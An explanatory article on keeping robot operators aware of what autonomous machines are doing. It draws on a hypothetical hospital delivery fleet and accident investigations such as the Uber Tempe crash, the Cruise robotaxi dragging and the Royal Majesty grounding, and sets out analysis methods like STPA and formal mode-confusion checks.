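# Keeping operators aware of what a robot is doing and deciding

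## What an operator needs to know about a robot

Many robots now do most of their work without a person steering them. Delivery robots cross hospitals and college campuses, warehouse robots move stock, and search robots enter places too dangerous for rescuers. Each robot still has an operator who is responsible for it. The operator sends it out, watches it from nearby or from a control room, and stops or helps it when something goes wrong.

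Operators act on what they believe the robot is doing, and that belief can be wrong. The robot may change its plan without sending a message, the message may be false, or an operator watching many other robots may miss a correct message. Such mistaken beliefs have led to accidents. Much of the vocabulary for describing these errors comes from aviation, where pilots supervised automated flight systems long before operators supervised fleets of robots.

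### Who counts as an operator

An operator is a person who directs or oversees a robot, on site or remotely, and can intervene. The term covers jobs that have little in common.

A person at the controls steers the robot directly, sometimes from another room through its cameras. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which sets safety requirements for machines sold there, calls this person the "driver", whether they ride on the machine, walk beside it or guide it by remote control. Drivers get constant feedback because the robot moves when they push a lever, so they tend to notice within seconds if they are mistaken about the robot.

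A supervisor has no such feedback. The regulation treats supervisors separately, as the people responsible for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that keep their essential safety functions working without an operator's permanent involvement. Supervisors work remotely and intermittently. They can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state, and only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices work. The machine has to give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and send alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or impending, that call for intervention. The clause sets a demanding standard but leaves the manufacturer to work out how to meet it.

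Supervisors often oversee several robots at once. Some watch camera feeds for long stretches, while others manage by exception, turning to a robot when an alert comes in. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked where people looked while they monitored two robots. Each robot had ceiling, head and gripper views, so the screen showed six video streams. Twelve robots with the same cameras would produce 36. Nobody can follow 36 videos, so a supervisor of twelve robots has to rely on status messages for most of the robots most of the time.

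Another kind of operator is the remote helper, whom the machine contacts when it needs help. Self-driving vehicles are the best-known case. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation report by US Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes how companies still rely on remote staff to help vehicles through difficult driving situations. The robotaxi company Waymo, in a statement quoted in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, said that its driving system contacts staff when it meets something ambiguous, and that they do not passively monitor vehicles for moments to step in. The system can also reject their suggestions. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, told the senator's office that its specialists can give information or advice but cannot drive, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only when it can find a safe way to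 do so.

Helpers therefore have two difficulties that drivers do not. They join in the middle of a situation, without knowing how the vehicle got there, and have to work out what is happening from whatever it sends. They also cannot assume that the vehicle took their advice.

People who only share a corridor with a robot, such as nurses or cleaners, are not operators. They cannot direct the robot, and may know nothing about its plans except what the operator tells them.

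### Three levels of situational awareness

Mica Endsley, an American human factors researcher, defined situational awareness in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. Some researchers dispute the concept, but her definition remains the usual starting point. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of research on people working with AI systems, adopts it.

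Take a hospital delivery robot with blood samples on board, standing in front of a lift.

- **Perception.** The operator sees on the map that the robot is stationary beside lift B.
- **Comprehension.** The operator knows that the robot normally boards within twenty seconds and has now stood there for two minutes. The lift is probably not answering its call, and the samples will be late.
- **Projection.** The operator foresees that in another minute the robot will give up on lift B and drive to lift A through the entrance hall, which is full of visitors at this hour.

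The operator can act before the robot reaches the visitors only at the third level, projection. Projection depends on the other two levels, so a wrong position on the map leads to errors at both higher levels. Even with accurate perception, an operator may not understand the situation or predict what comes next. A new operator can read every number on the screen correctly without knowing that two minutes at a lift is unusual.

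These "elements" include the robot's inner workings as well as its surroundings. The National Academies want research on operators' awareness of an AI system's status, goals, task progress, confidence and projected actions, and of whether the data behind them are valid. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives a more concrete list, which includes joint faults, motor temperatures, the behaviour the robot is executing, and the robot's own model of its environment, including which objects the model contains and whether the robot has located itself on a map.

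The robot's model of its surroundings is easy to overlook. The robot acts on that model, while the operator sees the actual corridor through a camera. If a door is open but the robot's map shows it closed, an operator with a perfect view of the door will still predict the wrong route.

### True, reported and believed state

Three descriptions of the same robot exist at any moment, and they need not agree.

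The **true state** is the actual condition and activity of the robot and its surroundings. The **reported state** is what the robot's messages and display show. The **believed state** is what the operator thinks the true state is. Safe supervision requires the believed state to match the true state, at least in the respects that matter for the operator's next action. Operators usually learn about the true state through the reported state, though they may also have a camera, a window or a phone call from a ward.

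Two kinds of error can break the match. The display may show a state that the robot is not in, or it may show the correct state but the operator misreads it or never sees it. The table shows both errors for a robot stuck at a lift.

| True state | Reported state | Believed state | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck at lift | Stuck at lift | Stuck at lift | Nothing |
| Stuck at lift | Moving | Moving | The report is false |
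| Stuck at lift | Stuck at lift | Moving | The operator misread or missed a true report |
| Stuck at lift | Moving | Stuck at lift | The report is false, but the operator knows better, perhaps from a camera |

The operator can't tell the cases in the second and third rows apart, because in both they are confident that the robot is moving and are wrong. The cases need different fixes, since better training won't correct a false screen and a more accurate sensor won't help an operator who was looking at another robot. The case in the fourth row ends well but is still a fault, because the next operator may not have the camera open.

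An operator can receive a false report even when the robot does not misrepresent what it has measured. The robot may have lost track of its position and be sending the wrong one. Or the report may have been true when the robot sent it but now be too old to act on, which makes it **stale data**. Displays keep showing the last value they received, and a value from two minutes ago can look exactly like one from two seconds ago.

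### Modes, telemetry and unannounced decisions

A **mode** is a robot setting that determines what effect a command or event has. Suppose a robot that delivers samples has a "resume" button on its control screen. In delivery mode the button sends the robot on to its destination, and in return mode it sends the robot back to its charger. An operator who thinks the robot is in delivery mode when it is in return mode will press the button and send the samples to the charger. This mistake about which mode the robot is in is called **mode confusion**.

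Simple machines change mode only when someone switches them. More autonomous machines also change mode on their own when they reach a preset target or to protect themselves or people nearby, so the operator has to keep track of changes that nobody made. The reason to notify operators of mode changes, according to *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026), is that a person who misunderstands the system's state may take the wrong action or fail to act. A failure to act is harder to notice because there is no input for the screen to respond to.

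In a 2002 talk, *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, Bredereke started from the idea that a machine must not surprise its user in matters of safety, and expressed it in terms a software engineer could check. Bredereke treats the user's mental model as a specification and the machine as its implementation. When both are described at a suitable level of abstraction, the machine must be a "refinement" of the model, which means it may add detail but may do only what the model allows. Bredereke's example was Rolland, an autonomous wheelchair with a ring of sonar sensors and electronics that tap the line between joystick and motors. The user's model can be far simpler than the wheelchair. Users don't need to know about sonar if they expect the wheelchair to slow down or stop near obstacles, but their model is wrong if they expect it to go wherever the joystick points. Operators likewise don't need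 to know most of the detail, provided that what they don't know cannot surprise them dangerously.

**Telemetry** is the stream of measurements and status messages that a robot sends to its operator, such as its position, speed, battery charge, mode and current task. Telemetry often shows the effects of a choice without recording the choice itself. For example, if a robot turns left where the operator expected it to go straight, its position data will show the turn, but the telemetry may not record that the robot considered two corridors and picked one.

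An **unannounced decision** is a choice that the robot makes and carries out without telling the operator when it matters. A decision is still unannounced if the robot sends a message only after it has finished, or if an engineer reads about it in a log the next morning. The term doesn't imply concealment. The designers may simply have regarded rerouting, for example, as a detail of navigation.

Such a decision changes the true state but not the operator's belief about it. The belief was correct a moment ago, and nothing prompts the operator to check whether it still is.

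### An example fleet

Most of the calculations from here on use the same imaginary fleet. One supervisor oversees 12 indoor delivery robots in a hospital during an 8-hour shift. The robots move at up to 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. Each makes about 40 choices an hour, and each choice is to reroute around a blockage, retry something that failed, wait, or skip a stop. These figures are illustrative, rounded to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and anyone with a real fleet would need to use their own.

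The choices add up quickly:

- 12 robots × 40 choices = 480 choices an hour, or one every 7.5 seconds;
- 480 × 8 hours = 3,840 choices a shift.

If the supervisor does nothing but watch robots and divides the time evenly, each robot gets five minutes of attention an hour. It makes about 37 of its 40 hourly choices while the supervisor is looking at another robot. At full speed, a robot covers 15 metres in ten seconds and 90 metres in a minute, far enough to leave one corridor and be well inside the next.

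Most of the 3,840 choices are harmless, and a supervisor who received a message about each one would have time for little else. A few cause problems because they contradict something the supervisor is relying on.

### A reroute without a message

At 10:14:00, Robot 7 leaves the hospital pharmacy for Ward 4. The supervisor's map shows its planned route as a line through the north corridor, with the status "Delivering to Ward 4" beside it. The map draws the line once, at departure, but updates a dot showing the robot's current position every second.

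At 10:15:10 a cleaner calls to ask whether any robots are due in the south corridor. The supervisor checks the map, sees no route there, and says the corridor is clear. The cleaner starts mopping, facing away from the entrance. The supervisor turns to Robot 3, which cannot get through a door.

At 10:15:30 Robot 7 finds a hospital bed blocking the north corridor. It waits twenty seconds, but the bed doesn't move, so at 10:15:50 the robot decides to go to Ward 4 through the south corridor instead. It sends no message about the change. The cleaner is 60 metres away, 15 metres past the south corridor's entrance, and the robot takes 40 seconds to get there at full speed. At 10:16:30 its obstacle sensors stop it just behind the cleaner, who steps back in surprise onto the wet floor.

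The supervisor's answer was correct at 10:15:10, but the robot's state changed at 10:15:50 and the supervisor's belief was then out of date. By then the cleaner was relying on the same belief and had no screen to check it against. On the supervisor's display, the route line became wrong at 10:15:50, while "Delivering to Ward 4" remained true throughout. The moving dot showed the robot's position correctly, but the supervisor missed it.

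Even an attentive supervisor could have missed Robot 7's whole trip. A supervisor who checked all 12 robots in strict rotation, for five seconds each, would return to Robot 7 once a minute, and the robot took only 40 seconds to get from its decision to the cleaner. An investigator who cited the dot as evidence of inattention could therefore be wrong.

Programming Robot 7 to report only the choices it classes as dangerous would not have helped either, because its data showed the south corridor as an ordinary free route. Only someone who knew about both the cleaner and the reroute could have seen the danger, and the supervisor knew only about the cleaner. If the robot had sent a one-line message about the reroute at 10:15:50, the supervisor would have had both facts and 40 seconds left to press stop.

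## How hidden decisions and false reports have led to accidents

Robot 7's supervisor had a wrong belief because the robot changed its route without sending a message. A false report can have the same result, and so can a true report of a mode change if the operator misses it or cannot interpret it. Accidents have happened in all three ways. Three of the investigations described here are by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The machines involved include cars, a drone and a ship on autopilot. They are bigger and faster than a hospital robot, but the people responsible for them depended on the same kinds of reports.

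### Decisions that nobody announced

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph. One operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, and the car hit her at 39 mph, killing her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

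The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions at each switch, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or continue along the next lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

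By then the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than Uber's software allowed. In emergencies of this kind, the software used what Uber called "action suppression". It held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The car gave no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

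During that one second, the design depended on the operator to act but gave her no sign that she needed to. She had also spent five of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

An alert at the start of the delay would have warned the operator of the emergency, but with only 1.2 seconds left before impact, it might not have saved the pedestrian. About 19 minutes earlier, the car had sounded an alert because its driving software was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster in an emergency, but probably not fast enough.

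The car already had a more promising remedy, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Uber's modifications switched these off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real margin would have been smaller. Uber later got Volvo's system working alongside its own. Uber also removed action suppression and reported no rise in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

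In Tempe the software made the hidden decision, but in an accident at an open-pit mine in Western Australia, a control room operator made it. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, from the state's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes a night shift on which the operator directed an autonomous haul truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of a manned water cart coming the other way did not know that the truck would turn, and tried to swerve clear when its path became apparent. The truck detected the cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not avoid a collision. The driver had minor injuries.

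This case is less clear-cut than Tempe because the cart had a system that let the driver follow the truck's path. WorkSafe WA still lists the unmarked intersection among the direct causes, and criticises how the mine planned and assigned roads in the control system. Marking the intersection before releasing it for use would have been a simple fix, and drivers would then have known that trucks might turn there, even while watching the road instead of a screen. Much like the cleaner in the south corridor, the driver was in the path of a machine whose plan had changed.

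### A machine that misjudged its own situation

A display cannot show the true state if the machine has misjudged it. At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines in the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

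| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi's software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to its video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software detects wheel slip and begins to slow the taxi |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, with the pedestrian underneath |

Pulling out of traffic is reasonable after a side impact, but it was the wrong thing to do with a person under the car. The taxi dragged her about 20 feet, and might have gone on for up to 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel slip. Before dragging her, it had stood still for only a twentieth of a second, so the remote staff had no chance to stop it from setting off again.

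It is less certain what the remote staff believed. The taxi first sent them a three-second clip that covered only the collision. Once connected, they saw that the car was already pulling over. To Koopman, they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. But Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise's internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw.

Koopman argues that the taxi should have needed at least the remote team's approval before it moved again. This rule would have worked even though the software misjudged the collision, because it would have applied after any collision. But it would also make some cars block a lane after minor bumps while they waited for an answer.

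The next day, regulators and city officials also formed a wrong belief. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's disclosures, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. According to the report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the first briefings on 3 October. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video at those briefings without explaining what it showed. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and Cruise's staff did not mention the dragging. The law firm did not interview the officials, so its account is mainly the company's side. Even by that account, Cruise did not make sure that the officials had understood the video. A robot's designer makes the same mistake by assuming that an operator knows something because it was on the screen.

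### Mode changes that people missed or could not interpret

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot followed a programmed track using positions from a GPS receiver. NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) found that the receiver's antenna cable came loose about 52 minutes after departure. The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's heading and speed since the last known point. The estimate did not correct for wind and current, which carried the ship 17 nautical miles off its track over the next day and a half. At 10:25 pm on 10 June, it ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

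The receiver signaled the change with a one-second chirp, like a wristwatch alarm. From then on, its small screen showed "DR", for dead reckoning, and "SOL", which meant that it had no valid satellite position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat. The officers knew what the letters meant, but all of them testified that they had not seen them on this voyage, even though they had been reading coordinates off the same receiver every hour to plot the ship's position.

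The console did not show the change. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to check for that mark, so the map continued to show the *Royal Majesty* on its track. The officers relied on this false report, although another screen displayed a true one.

The autopilot had an alarm that should have caught the error, because it sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's own estimate by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same heading and speed data, so the two positions agreed even though both were wrong.

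The crew also had evidence from outside the bridge. Lookouts reported red lights that ships in the traffic lanes could not normally see, and later blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. An expected buoy never appeared, but because the GPS showed the ship on track, he told the captain that he had seen it.

An external alarm could have prevented the accident, but the installer had left the receiver's switch for one unconnected. The NTSB concluded that an external alarm, or an internal one that continued until someone silenced it, would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda. It also thought a systematic analysis of possible failures would probably have exposed the system's weaknesses.

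In the second case, a lever's function changed while its position stayed the same. Early on 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a drone with a 66-foot wingspan, when it crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes a ground station with two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. On the console used to fly the aircraft, one lever controlled the fuel valve, opening it in the forward position and closing it in the middle position. On the camera operator's console, the same lever adjusted the camera's iris and normally sat in the middle position.

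When the pilot's console froze, he transferred control to the other console. He did not consult the checklist, which required pilots to match the levers first. When control transferred, the lever that had held the iris setting shut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The console's main display was not showing engine data, because camera operators did not use that data. Another screen listed faults without ranking them by urgency, and every fault triggered the same tone. The pilot also found it hard to tell whether the second console had frozen too. It had not. According to the NTSB, he should have been able to restart the engine if he could have diagnosed the failure quickly. Instead, he sent the aircraft onto its programmed lost-contact route. Without power, it sank below the reach of the radio link, and nobody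 could regain control.

After the crash, engineers proposed a lock that would prevent a transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. It would have prevented the shutdown even if a pilot skipped the checklist. There had been a warning two years before the crash, when a US Coast Guard crew lost an engine in the same way on a very similar aircraft and restarted it.

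A truck that is shut down can look the same from the ground as one that is ready to move. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a mine where two autonomous haul trucks lost wireless contact and stopped, as their protocol required. Two operators went out to recover them manually, and the trucks drove forward as the operators tried to board.

### Why people do not notice

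People tend to monitor automation less closely when it is usually right, which is called **automation complacency**. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS had been reliable for three and a half years. In Tempe, the operator had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself. In the hospital fleet, if one in 1,000 of the robots' choices needed the supervisor to step in, a shift of 3,840 choices would include about four of them, or one every two hours. A supervisor who examined every choice would check roughly 1,000 harmless ones for each that needed intervention.

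Alarms can make operators more complacent. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were supposed to watch the receiver's status, with the position alarm as a backup. Earlier GPS faults had usually set off the alarm, so the officers came to rely on it instead of watching the receiver, which is safe only for faults the alarm can detect. The NTSB calls this reliance on the backup "primary/backup inversion", a term from the researchers Wiener and Curry.

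A second explanation is the **out-of-the-loop problem**. People who control a machine themselves have to keep gathering information about it, and they practise dealing with whatever goes wrong. Once the machine does the work, their knowledge of the situation is less current and they have fewer chances to practise. These accidents are better evidence of lost knowledge than of lost skill. The *Royal Majesty*'s second officer, for example, had joined the ship only 40 days before the grounding and had learned its navigation system on the job, mostly in routine conditions, so he may never have learned to recognise a fault. Either way, a designer cannot assume that operators will have the necessary skill when the automation fails.

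People may also have no reason to check, because a false display often looks normal. Some checks only repeat the original error. The officers' hourly plots fell on the planned track because they came from the same receiver as the map. A useful check has to draw on an independent source. The ship had one, a Loran-C receiver, which worked out the ship's position from radio stations on land. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, where GPS was at least 15 miles out.

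The absence of an expected buoy or status message is particularly easy to miss because nothing signals it. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the ship's owner, the NTSB asked for watchkeeping rules that would require officers to tell the captain whenever they failed to see a navigational aid. A robot fleet could similarly alert its supervisor when an expected arrival or message is overdue.

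### Perceiving, understanding and predicting

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation*, classified errors from a US database of voluntary aviation incident reports by which of the three levels of situational awareness had failed. Of these errors, 76.3% were failures to perceive something correctly, 20.3% were failures to understand it, and 3.4% were failures to predict what would happen next. In about 35% of all the errors, people failed to look at information that was available. In about another 24%, the information was missing or hard to detect.

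Based on these figures, designers should first make sure that the right facts reach the operator and that the operator notices them. But the figures probably understate errors at the other two levels. Someone who never perceives a fact cannot misunderstand it, so an early error can hide a later one. The reports also came from people describing their own incidents, who may recall a missed reading more easily than a poor prediction.

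Some of the accidents above involved failures at more than one level. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers failed to perceive the letters on the receiver, and the second officer heard about the red lights but did not understand what they meant. The Predator's pilot perceived the loss of height but could not explain it. The water cart's driver did not foresee the turn in time. Larger letters would have helped the ship's officers, but the Predator's pilot needed a display that connected the falling altitude with the closed fuel valve.

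### Does "loss of awareness" blame the operator?

Saying that an operator "lost situational awareness" may only restate that the operator was wrong, while implying that the operator was at fault. Green makes this objection about the Tempe crash in *Death By Uber 4*. He accepts the NTSB's account of how repeated, uneventful trips wore down the operator's vigilance, but objects that the NTSB then named her as the probable cause and Uber as only a contributor. In his view, a term like "automation complacency" locates the fault in the person's mind.

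The NTSB's wording partly supports the objection. In all three of its investigations described here, the statement of probable cause begins with a person's failure: the distracted operator in Tempe, the officers who relied too much on automation, and the pilot who skipped the checklist. The Tempe report also calls the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, Uber should have planned for it. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, even though it rarely checked. It also cut the crew of each car from two people to one in autumn 2017.

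Uber's design made inattention likely and dangerous, but the operator's conduct also mattered. The operator streamed a television show throughout the test drive, which is more than the gradual loss of attention that anyone might suffer, and the NTSB had good grounds for thinking that an attentive person could have reacted.

The objection is a good reason to be specific in describing a failure. An engineer can fix "the console's main display showed no engine data after the transfer", while "the pilot lost awareness of the engine" is more likely to lead to a reprimand. After Nogales, the NTSB asked for design changes to prevent accidental engine shutdowns and for clear warnings, in order of urgency, when an engine stops or a console freezes. Uber changed its operators' working conditions as well as its software. It put a second person back in each car and fitted a camera system that chimes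 when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds.

### The five accidents compared

| Accident | What the machine did | What it showed | What people believed | What would have closed the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Held off braking for one second in an emergency | No alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | The operator was looking away and had no sign of an emergency | Leaving Volvo's own warning and braking system on |
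| Haul truck and water cart, Western Australia | Turned at an unmarked intersection, as the control room had directed | Its path, on a system in the cart | The cart's driver did not expect the turn | Marking the intersection before using it |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | Registered a side impact and pulled over with a pedestrian underneath | A three-second clip of the collision, then live video | Accounts differ on what remote staff knew | Requiring remote approval before moving after a collision |
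| *Royal Majesty*, near Nantucket, 1995 | Switched from satellite positions to dead reckoning | A one-second chirp and small letters in the chart room, but a normal map at the console | The ship was on its track | Connecting the external alarm |
| Predator B, near Nogales, 2006 | Shut off its fuel when control moved between consoles | No engine data on the main display, and a list of unranked faults | The pilot did not know why the aircraft was losing height | Blocking the transfer while the levers disagreed |

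## Listing what the operator must know and where belief can go wrong

The map on Robot 7's display showed the robot's position and its plan at departure, but not its current plan. The designers could have found this flaw on paper. Finding such gaps takes four steps, which are best done before anyone draws a screen, because a screen drawn first tends to show whatever data the robot already sends.

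### Step one: work back from the operator's decisions

Endsley's method for this step is **goal-directed task analysis**. An analyst interviews experienced operators about their goals, breaks each goal into the decisions it involves, and lists the information each decision needs at the three levels of situational awareness. The analyst asks what operators would ideally want to know, because asking which parts of the current screen they use would only reproduce that screen.

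The hospital supervisor's goals include delivering samples on time and keeping people in the corridors safe. Three of the resulting decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Perceive | Understand | Predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can I tell a cleaner that this corridor is clear? | Every robot's position and current route | Which robots could divert into the corridor | Whether one will arrive before the cleaner finishes |
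| Should I send someone to a stationary robot? | How long it has stood there, and its cargo | Whether the wait is normal | When the cargo will be late |
| Should I stop this robot now? | Its speed and the people nearby | Whether it has detected them | Where it will come to rest, and what it will block |

Operators do not need everything on such a list all the time. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (2025), Senaratne, Tian and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked alongside robots. Their fields included disaster response, mine inspection and surgery, according to *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams* (2025), a summary from CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study. The researchers reject the common assumption that operators should ideally know everything at every moment. An operator may need to know very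 little while a capable robot works in easy surroundings, and much more once the surroundings become difficult or the robot can do less by itself.

The study identifies five ways an operator's awareness can fail to match what the situation requires. The results in the table are from CSIRO's list, and the examples are from the hospital fleet.

| Shortfall | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
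| Late | The supervisor takes four minutes to realise that Robot 3 cannot get through a door | Delayed action |
| Lost | While dealing with another robot, the supervisor forgets about Robot 3 | Missed action |
| Inaccurate | The supervisor thinks Robot 7 is in the north corridor when it is in the south one | Wrong or unnecessary action |
| Incomplete | The supervisor knows that Robot 5 has stopped, but not why | Confusion |
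| Excess | The supervisor receives a message about each of the fleet's 480 choices an hour | Overload and fatigue |

Designers easily overlook the risk of giving operators too much information. According to Senaratne and colleagues, most attempts to improve operators' awareness tell them more, which tends to add to their mental load.

The reroute in the south corridor shows how quickly the supervisor's need for information can change. Before 10:15:10 the supervisor had little reason to care which corridor Robot 7 used. Once the supervisor had told the cleaner by phone that the south corridor was clear, any route through it mattered until the cleaner finished. Nothing about the robot had changed, and it had no way to detect the call. The list therefore needs to include when each item starts and stops mattering. The system will have some of these times only if the supervisor enters them, for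 example by marking a corridor as occupied.

Interviews reveal the needs people already know they have, so operators rarely ask for information about a failure they have never experienced. The CSIRO framework does not fill that gap, because it classifies kinds of shortfall but does not specify how much awareness a particular moment requires. Goal-directed task analysis identifies which facts the designer should supply, but not how the operator might form false beliefs about them.

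### Step two: ask how a belief could become false

**System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)** is a hazard analysis method that Leveson and Thomas set out in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). It covers unsafe control as well as broken parts. A controller, which can be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses each command using a **process model**, its picture of what the process is doing and how it will respond. An operator's process model includes the believed state. A sensible command can be dangerous if the model is wrong.

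The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws who can command whom. For each command, the analyst asks whether it would create a hazard if the controller:

- did not give it;
- gave it;
- gave it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- stopped it too soon or kept it up too long.

The last task is to work out how each unsafe case could come about.

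Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance on the University of York's website, apply STPA to a quarry where driverless haulers carry rock between two crushers. People drive a loader and an excavator on the same site. A program called Fleet Control runs the haulers, but a remote operator can take one over, for instance to remove it for repair. The takeover works like this:

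1. The operator sends "Request Control" to Fleet Control.
2. Fleet Control grants or rejects the request.
3. If it grants the request, it sends "Approve Checkout" to the hauler, which switches to the operator's remote control.
4. When the operator hands the hauler back, Fleet Control sends it "Take Control Back".

The losses are injury, death and damaged equipment. The hazards are that a hauler comes too close to people, enters a dangerous area, squeezes someone or cannot stop properly.

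A missing "Request Control" is not directly dangerous. But if the operator's device sends one unintentionally, Fleet Control may release a hauler to an operator who does not know about it, and the hauler could enter an area where people are working. An unintended "Approve Checkout", caused by a software fault or a transmission error, could leave a hauler moving with no controller connected. Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session, even though they had simplified the case.

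They judge that a late "Request Control" would at worst frustrate the operator. That is reasonable if the hauler is due for repair, but not if the operator is asking for control because the hauler is heading towards someone. An analyst should record the assumption that the request isn't urgent next to the judgment, so that somebody revisits it if operators start using the remote control in emergencies.

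Baumgart and Punnekkat analyse the messages, and do not go on to the operator's process model. Adding it takes one more question, which is who each party thinks is in control. After an unintended "Request Control" that Fleet Control grants:

- Fleet Control has handed the hauler to the operator;
- the hauler is set to obey the remote control;
- the operator thinks Fleet Control is still running the hauler.

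All the equipment may be working as designed, yet nobody is controlling the hauler.

The analyst then looks for ways the operator's beliefs could become false. Feedback might arrive late, never arrive, or be wrong, or the operator might miss it. Training might also have given the operator a wrong idea of how the machine works. Suppose the operator presses the button to hand the hauler back, but "Take Control Back" never reaches the hauler. If the remote control immediately shows "handed back", the operator will believe that Fleet Control has the hauler when the hauler is still set to obey the remote. The display should change only when the hauler confirms who controls it.

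An analyst can find the problem with Robot 7 by asking the same questions, without having to imagine a bed in one corridor and a mop in the other. The command is "stop", and it is unsafe not to give it when a robot is heading into a corridor that the supervisor has declared clear. The supervisor might not press stop because the robot's last known route went somewhere else and the supervisor gets no feedback when the route changes.

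Standard STPA examines one control action at a time. Baumgart and Punnekkat warn that it can miss combinations of actions, cascading failures and changes of state, and that it does not check whether all the machines have consistent information about the system's state. They suggest adding a state-based method such as Petri nets, diagrams that can show which states several machines can be in at once. STPA also gives no probabilities, so an analyst who finds 15 unsafe actions must rank them by judgement or another method.

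### Step three: look for modes that seem the same

Degani and Heymann, in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002), developed a systematic way to check for mode confusion. They draw one diagram of the machine's actual states and another of the simpler set the operator has learned from the manual, training and display. They run both diagrams through the same events and look for a point where the operator's diagram wrongly predicts what the machine does. As with Bredereke's wheelchair, the operator's diagram can safely leave out details that the task does not depend on.

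Suppose each hospital robot has four modes:

- **Docked:** at the pharmacy, ready for a job.
- **Driving:** on its way somewhere.
- **Waiting:** stopped for an obstacle, and will set off by itself when the path clears.
- **Held:** stopped until the supervisor presses "resume", even if the path clears.

The analyst first lists every transition and marks the ones that the robot makes without a command.

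| From | Event | To | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docked | Staff send it on a job | Driving | Person |
| Driving | It arrives back at the pharmacy | Docked | Robot |
| Driving | It meets an obstacle | Waiting | Robot |
| Waiting | The obstacle clears | Driving | Robot |
| Waiting | Two minutes pass | Held | Robot |
| Driving | The supervisor presses "stop" | Held | Person |
| Waiting | The supervisor presses "stop" | Held | Person |
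| Held | The supervisor presses "resume" | Driving | Person |

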